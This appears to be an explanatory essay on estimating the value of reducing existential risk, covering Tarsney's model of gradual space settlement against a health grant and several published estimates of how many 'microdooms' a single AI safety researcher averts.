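The same issue arises for someone who accepts the constant-risk model but doesn't know what *r* is. Suppose they have 90% credence that it is 20% per century and 10% credence that it is 0.1%. It is tempting to average the two risks, which gives 18%, and conclude that surviving this century is worth 1/0.18, or under six centuries. But the quantity to average is the value of survival in each case:

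**0.9 × 1/0.2 + 0.1 × 1/0.001 = 4.5 + 100 ≈ 104 centuries**

A microdoom is then worth about 104 million life-years, nearly nineteen times the value calculated from the average risk. About 96% of that value comes from the possibility the person considers unlikely.

The two methods differ because the person's estimate of the risk should change as humanity survives. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 99%. Anyone alive after ten centuries should therefore consider the two levels about equally likely, and anyone alive after thirty should be almost 99% confident in the lower one. Using 18% for every century leaves out this change. Uncertainty about a constant risk has much the same effect as a time of perils, because the expected risk falls the longer humanity survives.

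This reasoning holds only if the action averts a full microdoom whichever risk level is correct. Many projects would instead remove some share of whatever risk exists. A project that removes one part in 200,000 of the risk averts a microdoom if the risk is 20%, but only 1/200 of a microdoom if the risk is 0.1%. It gains *fv*, or 5 million life-years, in both cases, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its value. The figure of 104 applies in full if the person is confident about this century's risk and how far the project would lower it, and is unsure only about later centuries.

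The average is also very sensitive to small credences in very low risks. If the person moves one percentage point of credence from the 20% risk to a risk of one in a million, the average rises by 10,000 centuries under the infinite sum. If humanity can last at most a million years, the increase is about 100 centuries, which still roughly doubles the average. Moving the same percentage point to a 10% risk would add a twentieth of a century.

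## Modelling gradual settlement of space

A civilisation that spread to other stars would hold more people the longer it lasted. The constant-risk model leaves out this growth because it gives every century the same value, and the static capacity totals leave it out too. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models the spread, with a constant yearly hazard that can end it.

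Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health grant saves about 333 lives, at GiveWell's 2021 figure of roughly $3,000 each. At 30 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, or years in full health) per life, that is 10,000 QALYs. The second grant funds work on existential risk, such as pandemic research, and very slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He asks how low the hazard after those thousand years must be for the second grant to do more good.

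### The model

The expected value of the risk grant, L, is:

**EV(L) = p × ∫₀ᵀ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e⁻ʳᵗ dt**

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t | Years since the end of those thousand years, around 3022 | |
| T | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| v_e | Value of civilisation on Earth | 6 billion QALYs a year |
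| v_s | Value of civilisation around each settled star | 300 million QALYs a year |
| s | Speed of settlement | 0.1 light-years a year |
| t_l | When settlement begins | 0 |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light-years of Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light-year in the Milky Way, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the grant's effect | Varied |

The term in square brackets is the value that civilisation produces in year t, and e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that nothing has cancelled the grant's effect by then. Thorstad summarises v_e and v_s as values per century, but Tarsney's are per year, and the results below require yearly values.

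Two kinds of event can cancel the effect. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and build a civilisation. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022. Tarsney thinks the rate of replacement is at most one in a million per year, so a much higher r would have to come from catastrophes. For a grant that promoted a political reform, r would also include the chance that someone later reversed the reform, or achieved it without the grant.

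### Cubic growth against exponential decay

Settlers who spread in every direction at the same speed fill a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars inside it, therefore grows with the cube of time. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers reach about 92 stars in 1,000 years and 92,000 in 10,000 years. Exponential growth couldn't continue for long, because colonies in the interior have no empty stars nearby.

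The probability that the grant's effect lasts falls exponentially over time. If r is 0.000135 a year, the effect has an 87% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 26% chance of lasting 10,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 100,000.

The number of settled stars grows by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years but only 0.003% after 100,000. Each year adds more expected value than the one before until this growth rate falls below r. The expected value added per year therefore peaks at t = 3/r, or about 22,000 years in this example.

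As long as nearly all the value comes from within the Milky Way, the integral simplifies to:

**EV(L) ≈ p × (v_e/r + 8πds³v_s/r⁴)**

Here d is the number of stars per cubic light-year. Because the model depends on the fourth power of the hazard r, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the value of settlement by 10,000. Lowering the break-even hazard to a tenth would require a 10,000-fold cut in p, d or the value of each star.

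### The break-even hazard

Tarsney also runs a version in which people never leave the Solar System and civilisation ends within 500 million years. The table gives both versions' results in QALYs per $1 million, for comparison with the health grant's 10,000.

| Hazard per year | Hazard per century | With settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.4 | 0.12 |
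| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 330 million | 12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 470 billion | 120 |

The two grants break even at a hazard of 0.000135 a year (about 1.3% a century) with settlement, but without it the hazard has to be below 0.000000012 a year (roughly one in 800,000 per century). Even with no hazard, the Earth-only version yields just 60,000 QALYs.

Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk per century is far above the 1.3% threshold. If that risk continued indefinitely, the risk grant would produce about 0.4 QALYs. But r applies only after 3022, when a time of perils might be over, so someone can think this century is very dangerous and still expect the later hazard to be below the threshold. Tarsney considers 0.000135 per year to be at the high end of plausible long-run rates.

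At the break-even hazard, value accrues fastest when settlers have travelled about 2,200 light-years and reached roughly a million of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Ninety-nine per cent of the value accrues within 74,000 years. Unlike the largest capacity totals, the comparison therefore doesn't depend on people filling the Milky Way or lasting for trillions of years.

The starting date matters little. If settlement began 500 years later, the break-even hazard would fall only to 0.000133. The same formula gives about 0.000104 for a delay of 10,000 years.

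### How much $1 million reduces the risk

Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He supposes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on survival, about 10¹⁶ hours of work, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. So p is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which implies a cost of $50 trillion per microdoom.

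He notes that published estimates imply much larger effects. The table applies three of these estimates to his model and, as he does, treats their reductions in nearer-term risk as lasting until 3022.

| Basis for p | Microdooms averted per $1 million | Break-even hazard per year, with settlement | Break-even hazard per year, Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's lower bound | 0.00000002 | 0.000135 | 0.000000012 |
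| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest risk | 0.000000064 | 0.00018 | 0.000000038 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Benjamin Todd's 2017 estimate | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With Todd's estimate, settlement makes no visible difference to the threshold, because Earth alone provides enough value. A tenth of a microdoom is worth 26,000 to 32,000 life-years to people already alive, so the risk grant would beat the health grant even if nobody lived after them. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry similarly argue, in a 2022 critique of an earlier draft, that someone who thinks money can substantially reduce the danger in the next few decades has little need to count benefits a thousand years away.

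Friedman and colleagues mainly object that the model's hazard starts only in 3022, although sceptics doubt that the effects of a grant can last even a century. The model can include these doubts, because anything that undoes the grant's work before 3022 should lower p. But Tarsney bases his estimate of p on a thought experiment about labour, without forecasting what happens before 3022. Friedman and colleagues add that a humanity able to coordinate as completely as the thought experiment assumes would already be unlike ours, and that workers 500 years from now would need to predict only the remaining 500 years.

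These doubts could lower p considerably without moving the break-even hazard much. If the risk stayed at 20% in each of the nine centuries after this one, only 13% of a reduction in this century's risk would carry through to 3022. Multiplying Tarsney's p by 13% lowers the break-even hazard from 0.000135 to about 0.00008. A grant as likely to raise the risk as to lower it would be a more serious problem, because p would then be zero and no hazard would be low enough.

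### Slower settlement

Thorstad objects that people wouldn't keep moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Settlers on a new planet have plenty of land and resources, so they have little reason to leave until the planet becomes crowded. He assumes that a colony takes a thousand years to mature and that its people then travel five light-years, about the average distance between stars in the Milky Way, to found the next one. This reduces the speed of settlement to 0.005 light-years a year. He keeps Tarsney's other inputs and finds that the break-even hazard falls to 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.145% a century.

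The whole difference comes from settlement being 20 times slower, so that at any given date it has reached 8,000 times fewer stars. Because the hazard enters as a fourth power, the threshold falls by a factor of the fourth root of 8,000, or about 9.5. Thorstad understates his own case when he says that, with slower settlement, the health grant would be five hundred times as valuable as the risk grant at Tarsney's old threshold of 0.000135. The formula gives about 4,700 times.

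Thorstad's five-light-year steps don't fit the density he takes from Tarsney, who spreads the galaxy's stars evenly through a sphere 130,000 light-years in radius. That puts neighbouring stars about 36 light-years apart. Stars five light-years apart would be about 360 times as dense, and using that density raises Thorstad's threshold to about 0.00006. Tarsney's threshold would also rise, but by less, because his faster settlers soon leave the galaxy's dense disc.

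The thousand-year pause is also a guess. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes only 50 years, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for colonies to mature. The most eager colonists would determine how fast the frontier advances, and they might not wait for their planet to fill up. A 200-year pause would give a threshold of about 0.00004 using Tarsney's density. But Thorstad points out that habitable planets are much rarer than stars, and both versions assume that 300 million people live around each star as soon as settlers arrive.

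Greaves and Tarsney point out that slower settlement would also leave fewer galaxies within reach, because the universe is expanding. The model ignores this, but the omission hardly affects the choice between the two grants, which depends on the first tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

### When the inputs are uncertain

So far, each calculation has used a single value for every input. Tarsney thinks this is a mistake, because unlikely values can dominate the average here too. He doesn't try to specify a full probability distribution for each input. He sets minimum credences that he thinks only an overconfident person would go below:

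- **Settlement:** one in a thousand that humanity ever spreads to other stars, if it survives until 3022.
- **Low hazard:** one in a thousand that r is at most one in a million a year.
- **Fast travel:** one in a hundred that settlers move at 80% of the speed of light or more.
- **Digital minds:** one in a million that computers powered by most of a star's light produce at least 10²⁴ QALYs per star each year.

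The last three are conditional on settlement. He assigns the remaining probability to pessimistic values, with no settlement and a hazard of 0.001 a year.

| Possibilities included | Combined credence | Minimum QALYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 10⁻³ | 0.12 |
| Settlement, fast travel | 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| Settlement, low hazard | 10⁻⁶ | 470,000 |
| Settlement, digital minds | 10⁻⁹ | 11 million |
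| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

A one-in-a-million credence in settlement with a low hazard is enough to make the risk grant 47 times as good as the health grant. One reviewer suggested that the credences for fast travel and digital minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but accepting such low credences would not change the figure of 470,000 QALYs, which doesn't depend on fast travel or digital minds.

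Nearly all of those 470,000 QALYs come from cases where settlement happens, the hazard is low and the grant prevents extinction. The chance of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In the last row, most of the value comes from futures with both a low hazard and digital minds, and the chance that the grant brings about such a future is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Tarsney proposes measuring this dependence by ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before the recommendation changes. He suggests it might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic inputs, but 10⁻⁸ or more for someone who accepts Todd's estimate of p and thinks settlement, fast travel, digital minds and a very low hazard are each more likely than not. He concludes that the case for the risk grant is robust for people who simply maximise expected value,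 but that on some reasonable views it depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

The minimum credences rely on Tarsney's assumption that, in all the futures without digital minds on this scale, the average value per star is at least zero. Friedman and colleagues point out that settlers might take factory farming with them, or fill computers with suffering minds. If a star could hold as much suffering as Tarsney's digital minds have happiness, that future would cancel the value of ordinary human settlement even if it were only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ times as likely. The comparison would then depend on whether vast digital happiness is more likely than vast digital suffering. Friedman and colleagues think happiness probably outweighs suffering, so they don't claim to overturn the result.

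Tarsney raises a related worry himself. A civilisation might survive for a very long time but drift between good and bad institutions or values, so that its average value was close to zero. He doubts the good and bad would balance so closely. If they cancelled out all but a thousandth of the value per star, the break-even hazard would fall by a factor of less than six, to about 0.000024 a year.

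## Estimating one researcher's share of a field's effect

Tarsney estimated the effect of a $1 million grant as a share of what all of humanity could achieve. People estimating the value of a career in AI safety use the same top-down method on a smaller scale. They estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, how much the whole field reduces it, and how much of that reduction one more person accounts for. Published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

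### The 2015 calculator

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a colleague put an interactive tool online for people thinking of joining the field. The user enters three numbers:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do anyway
- the share of that risk that doubling the safety community would avert
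- the size of the community by the time such AI arrives

Suppose someone enters a 5% risk, a 5% share and a community of 2,000. Doubling the community would add 2,000 people and avert 5% of the risk, or 0.25 percentage points. Dividing that reduction equally among the added people gives 1.25 microdooms each.

One early user complained that the tool had replaced one number they couldn't estimate with two they also couldn't estimate. The tool's creators accepted that the inputs were hard to estimate, but found it easier to give a reasonable range for each input than for the final answer. They expected the result to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth.

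They also suggested comparing a career's estimated effect with an equal share of living people's influence over the future. Together, people alive today may have a lot of influence, and there are fewer than ten billion of them, so an equal share is about one in ten billion. If someone's estimate for an AI safety career is much lower, they can probably find a better use for their share.

That is a very low bar. Reducing existential risk by one in ten billion, or 0.0001 microdooms, saves 0.8 present lives in expectation. A single $5,000 donation to GiveWell's charities would do slightly more for people alive today. Anyone with a choice of research careers also has more than an equal share of the world's influence. The benchmark is therefore useful only for ruling out hopeless careers, since a career can meet it without being a good one.

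### From the average to the next person

In 2022, Jordan Taylor published a table of the expected value of an AI safety career under several sets of opinions, from very sceptical to very worried. Taylor found that the work looks unimportant only to someone who is confident that the field will have plenty of staff, that its research will almost certainly be useless, and that humanity will soon go extinct anyway.

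In the columns of Taylor's table where safety work is plausibly important, the field has a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI systems would otherwise have harmful goals. Taylor then divides this chance by the number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, each person's share is one in 10,000, or 100 microdooms, before it is multiplied by the probability that the systems would have harmful goals.

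A commenter objected that this is an average, and that the next person to join would add less. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000.

Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the accompanying spreadsheet. It treats each new researcher's contribution as a fixed fraction of the previous one's, so contributions shrink exponentially. The user sets the rate by answering a question about how much of the field's effect would remain if it were half the size. If the answer is *h*, which must be more than a half, the next person's contribution compared with the average is:

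**marginal ÷ average = k ÷ (eᵏ − 1), where k = 2 ln[h ÷ (1 − h)]**

| Effect left if the field were halved | Next person's contribution, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 90% | 5% |

At 75%, the 100 microdooms become 27. But exponential decay also limits what the field can achieve. In the 75% case, the existing researchers already achieve eight-ninths of the effect that any number of people could have, and doubling the field would increase its effect by only 11%. That is hard to believe of a field with about a thousand people working on a problem they consider mostly unsolved.

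The commenter proposed a gentler curve, in which each doubling of the field's total work removes the same share of the risk. Another participant doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve. A brilliant researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal in a large organisation, in which case extra people would add more than the average, at least for a while.

### Why each doubling might help equally

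The argument for the gentler curve starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simplified problem that is solved completely once people have put in D units of work, with no benefit before then. If D could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to a million researcher-years, it is about as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 2,000 and 4,000. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success.

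This is a logarithmic curve. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models the value of a little extra work on a risk as the probability of facing the risk multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. On a logarithmic curve, that chance is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. If the total is ten times as large, an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much.

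Cotton-Barratt argues elsewhere that the same curve should apply to all the problems in a research field taken together. Suppose their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, the problems that take about ten years each will together yield as much as those that take about one year each, but will need ten times the work.

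The curve doesn't depend on researchers picking problems in exactly that order. Cotton-Barratt tried an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and had researchers work on all of them at once without knowing which were easy. With logarithmic returns, the usefulness of an extra unit of work would fall by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the example, it fell by a factor of 1.4, and with 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9.

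He warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. AI safety could easily meet two of these conditions, because the field is young and a single breakthrough might account for most of its value.

### Jurkovic's formula

Nikola Jurkovic applied a logarithmic curve to AI safety and gave the answer in microdooms. He imagines an ideal workforce, far larger than the present one, that would lower existential risk by an absolute amount A compared with having nobody in the field. If M is the ideal size, a field of N people achieves A × ln N ÷ ln M. The next person therefore adds:

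**gain = A × ln[(N + 1) ÷ N] ÷ ln M**

Jurkovic sets A at 20 percentage points, N at 350 and M at 100,000. The logarithm of 351/350 is 0.00285 and the logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so the gain is about 49 microdooms.

The field has grown since then. At 1,100 people, the same formula gives about 16 microdooms, and at 2,000 it gives about 9. Someone using the original figure today would overstate their contribution by a factor of roughly three to six, even if every other assumption were correct.

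The result depends much more on A than on the ideal size. Doubling A doubles the result, while raising the ideal size from 100,000 to a million lowers it by only a sixth, because the formula uses the logarithm of that size. Jurkovic's figure of 20 percentage points for A makes sense only for someone who thinks AI would pose a risk of at least 20% without any safety work. For someone who puts that risk at 5%, A can't exceed five points, and the gain at 1,100 people is at most 4 microdooms.

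The formula also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered existential risk by 10 percentage points, half of the 20 points that 100,000 people could achieve. Few people would claim that much for the field's early work. The figure is so high because the curve starts at a single researcher, where Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns to fail. If the curve started at 100 people instead, the same 20 points would be spread over ten doublings rather than almost seventeen, and the 351st person would avert 83 microdooms.

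### The gain per doubling

The commenter's version avoids choosing a starting point or an ideal size. If P is the remaining risk and d is the share of it that one doubling removes, the next person adds:

**gain = P × d × log₂(1 + 1/N)**

The last term is the fraction of a doubling that one person represents, which is about 1/1,390 for a field of 2,000 people. If P and d are both 5%, doubling the field averts 0.25 percentage points of risk, and the next person to join averts about 1.8 microdooms. This is more than the average of 1.25 microdooms across the 2,000 newcomers, because the first contributes more than the last.

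Jurkovic uses the same formula with different inputs. His 20 percentage points, spread over the doublings from one person to 100,000, come to 1.2 points per doubling, nearly five times the 0.25 used here. That accounts for the whole difference between his estimate of 9 microdooms at 2,000 people and the estimate of 1.8 here.

Unless the field is very small, the result is very close to 1.44 × P × d ÷ N. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a more general version, in which the effect of extra resources is the product of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Here P corresponds to importance, d to tractability and 1/N to neglectedness. The product holds for any curve if tractability can change as the field grows, and keeping d fixed makes the returns logarithmic.

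### Headcount or accumulated work

Both formulas use the number of people in the field, but the argument for logarithmic returns is about all the work done before AI becomes dangerous. Using total work instead of the number of people can give a different answer.

Suppose the field has 2,000 people this year, has always grown by 21% a year and will keep doing so. It has done about 9,500 researcher-years of work so far. If dangerous AI is ten years away, the total by then will be about 64,000 researcher-years, and someone who works for all ten years contributes 1/6,400 of it. With P and d both at 5%, that is 0.56 microdooms, less than a third of the estimate based on headcount.

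If dangerous AI is only three years away, the total will be about 17,000. A person who works until then averts 0.64 microdooms, slightly more than in the ten-year case, with less than a third of the work. Each year of work averts nearly four times as much risk because fewer people will have had time to contribute.

Cotton-Barratt used this effect to compare work aimed at AI arriving within two decades of 2015 with work aimed at the five decades after that. He collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that early arrival was about 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much total work. They also judged present-day work 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying these ratios (0.22 × 10 × 1.5) implies that extra work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra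 work on late arrival. The guesses are now mainly of historical interest.

He also considered that research might attract more research. If a year of research now raises the field's accumulated total by a percentage that persists as the field grows, that year should be compared with the 9,500 years already done, not the 64,000 that people will have done in a decade. In the example above, a single year of work is then worth 0.38 microdooms instead of 0.056. On his colleagues' guesses, this reverses the earlier result and makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

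### Estimates that divide the effect equally

Jurkovic gives a second, simpler estimate. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, and everyone who joined contributed equally, each would avert about 10 microdooms.

This estimate is also an average, but over people who haven't joined the field yet. If the same reduction of ten percentage points followed a logarithmic curve, the 351st person would avert 85 microdooms and the 10,000th would avert 3. With diminishing returns, then, the next person would contribute more than this average but less than Taylor's, which covered people already in the field.

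An estimate posted on LessWrong in April 2026 takes the older approach of dividing the field's effect by headcount. In the median case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 2.5 percentage points, or 10 microdooms per researcher over five years. In the low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point, or a hundredth of a microdoom each over 20 years. The estimate equates the median case to about five minutes of work per life saved, and the low case to about a year.

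These results are based on reading the 5% and the 1% as absolute reductions, because the author multiplies them directly by the years of life at stake. If they were relative reductions in a 10% risk, the results would fall to one microdoom and a thousandth of a microdoom. The estimate also does not correct for diminishing returns. On Jurkovic's curve, the next person to join a field of 2,500 adds about an eighth of the average contribution per person, which would reduce 10 microdooms to 1.3.

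| Estimate | People in the field | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | 350 | 20 at 100,000 people | 49 |
| The same, larger field | 1,100 | 20 at 100,000 people | 16 |
| Jurkovic, linear | 350 | 10 from growing to 10,000 people | 10 |
| April 2026, median case | 2,500 | 2.5 from the whole field | 10 |
| Gain per doubling | 2,000 | 0.25 per doubling | 1.8 |
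| April 2026, low case | 10,000 | 0.01 from the whole field | 0.01 |

The two results of 10 microdooms agree by coincidence, since one is an average over future recruits and the other over the whole field. All six estimates are for a typical newcomer and don't adjust for individual ability or for who else would have taken the job.

### How many people work on AI safety

The field's size is the easiest input to check. The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, found the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff at 70 technical organisations and 500 at 45 organisations that work on policy, governance or advocacy, for a total of 1,100. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

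The author found the organisations through online searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The list credits the Center for Human-Compatible AI with ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. He added that the list leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. By contrast, a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on the relevant risks. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

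Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The April estimate used 2,500, based on figures of around 2,000 heard in several conversations plus an allowance for growth. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships during the year. If even half of them found jobs in AI safety, the field would gain at least 1,000 people.

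The estimate also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. One reader of the April estimate suspected that most safety researchers work on making products more reliable, which may do little to prevent extinction. If only 200 of the 2,000 do relevant work, and doubling that group would remove 5% of a 5% risk, the next person to join it averts 18 microdooms instead of 1.8. But a newcomer with only a one-in-ten chance of doing relevant work would still avert 1.8 on average.

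### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk vary much more than estimates of the field's size. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2023. In the tournament, 89 forecasters with strong records and 80 subject experts debated their predictions before giving final answers. The forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. The two groups disagreed more on this question than on any other in the tournament.

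Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median probability they gave for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and the mean was about 9%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Joseph Carlsmith reached a similar figure by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, estimating a probability for each, and multiplying the probabilities. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he first estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

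All of these forecasts are dated. The tournament ended in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Grace's survey took place in 2023. Informed people disagreed widely at the time, and their views may have changed with the progress since then. Forecasts of extinction also leave out catastrophes that humanity survives.

The table applies the per-doubling formula to a field of 2,000. Its columns cover a tenfold range of values for d.

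| Remaining AI risk | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (tournament forecasters) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3% (tournament experts) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5% (median surveyed researcher) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% (Carlsmith's later minimum) | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The largest result, in microdooms, is more than 250 times the smallest. Even the smallest is hundreds of times the 2015 benchmark.

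### What a doubling achieves

Nobody has measured how much doubling AI safety work lowers the risk. The 5% in the examples comes from the commenter on Taylor's table, who suggested 5% to 10% without citing any data.

Other published figures are also judgements. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, defines a problem's solvability as the share of it that doubling the resources would solve. It suggests 10% to 100% for problems where progress is easy and 1% where progress is slow. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* reports that, around 2020, the organisation expected doubling the effort on AI to lower the risk of catastrophe by only 1%.

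*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, for most problems, doubling the resources should solve between 1% and 100% of the problem. The argument starts from a baseline of 10% per doubling. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and opportunities like that are rare. For a problem a tenth as tractable, multiplying the resources by a thousand (about ten doublings) would solve only 10% of it, and humanity could probably do better than that even on very hard problems such as starting a colony on Mars.

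This is a useful check on an estimate of 0.001%, but it applies only to work that helps solve a solvable problem. Research that speeds up dangerous AI could make d negative.

Cotton-Barratt's examples all come from fields other than AI safety, and they concern the shape of the returns curve. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. In a related pattern, manufacturing costs fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

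He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature scientific fields, but with its square root in young ones. If AI safety's effect grew with the square root of the field's size, the next person would add half as much as the average person. On Jurkovic's curve, the next person in a field of 2,000 adds about an eighth as much as the average. But the number of leading contributors is a rough measure of progress, and nobody knows whether it tracks reductions in risk.

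In medicine, researchers can use past results to estimate the gain from doubling total investment. In an illustration by Cotton-Barratt, investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in investment then adds 0.6 months of healthy life, so a doubling adds about 14 months. AI safety has no equivalent measure. Forecasts of catastrophe come closest, but they also change with progress in AI, so a rising forecast doesn't mean that safety research has failed.

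Past failure to solve the problem provides a little information about its difficulty. Cotton-Barratt shows that someone who started with no idea how hard a problem was, and has since seen work on it fail, should expect the total work needed to follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that the problem needs more than *x* times the work already done is then x⁻ᵅ, so doubling the work done so far would solve it with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵅ. That is 50% if α is 1 and 5% if α is 0.074. He sees no way to work out α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad range of solved problems. That sample would leave out unsolved problems, so the estimate would probably be too optimistic.

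A bottom-up estimate does not need d. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* makes one by comparing the probability of doom with and without a person's work. Its inputs are when human-level AI will arrive, how well that would go by default, when researchers will learn to make such systems safe, and how much the person helps an organisation that contributes to that research.

Suppose that AI at this level is equally likely to arrive on any day in the next 20 years, that researchers will find a solution during that period, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the AI arrives first. Someone who brings the solution forward by one day has about a one-in-7,300 chance of getting the solution in time, which averts 14 microdooms. Bringing it forward by an hour averts 0.6. A researcher may find it easier to think about days saved than about doublings of a field, but nobody has measured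 either.

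## Adjusting the estimate for a particular career

The figures in the last section are for a typical newcomer to AI safety. A particular person may be more or less productive than that, may take a job that somebody else would have done nearly as well, and may have many years or hardly any before dangerous AI arrives. The per-doubling formula can include all of this:

**fall in risk = P × d × log₂(1 + q/X) × c**

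As before, P is the remaining risk and d is the share of it that doubling the field's work would remove. The person contributes q quality-adjusted researcher-years, meaning years of work weighted by productivity relative to the field's average, and X is the field's total of these by the time dangerous AI arrives. The last term, c, is the share of the person's contribution that wouldn't have happened without them.

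### Productivity

Jurkovic also published a model in which 350 people together lower existential risk by ten percentage points, and their impact follows a Pareto distribution, with 10% of the people accounting for 90% of the impact.

| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 30th percentile | 20 |
| Median | 31 |
| 70th percentile | 61 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
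| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is ten percentage points divided by 350, and more than 90% of people fall below it. On a curve fitted to these percentiles, the most effective person accounts for about a third of the field's total effect, or a reduction in existential risk of three percentage points.

A newcomer who can't predict their rank should use the mean, because they have a small chance of being one of the few people with the most impact, though they will probably achieve much less than the mean. Someone who is sure they won't reach the top tenth should use a little under 50 microdooms, the average for the bottom 90% on the fitted curve. An established researcher can use their track record. If their work has already changed what others in the field do, 269 microdooms or more may be reasonable.

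All of these estimates are shares of what the existing field achieves, so they overstate what one more person would add. On Jurkovic's logarithmic curve, the 351st person averts 49 microdooms, about a sixth of the mean. The median person in the field averts 11% of the mean. If the same ratio holds among recruits, the median newcomer averts about 5 microdooms in a field of 350 and about 1 in a field of 2,000.

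The field is also larger now than the model assumes. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 technical staff, and dividing the same ten percentage points among them lowers the mean to about 160 and the median to under 20.

Nobody has measured how unevenly impact is spread in AI safety, so publication counts serve as a rough substitute. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) uses a 1989 study by Kyvik, which found that the more productive half of tenured staff at Norwegian universities wrote almost 85% of the publications. The other half therefore averaged about 30% of the overall mean. On Jurkovic's percentiles, the lower half averages 7% of the mean, so the choice of distribution changes a below-average researcher's estimate by a factor of more than four. Publication counts may understate the inequality, since they give an ignored paper the same weight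 as one that starts a new line of research.

### Replaceability

A footnote in *The impact you might have working on AI safety* suggests that if a person turned down a job, someone else would usually do it slightly worse.

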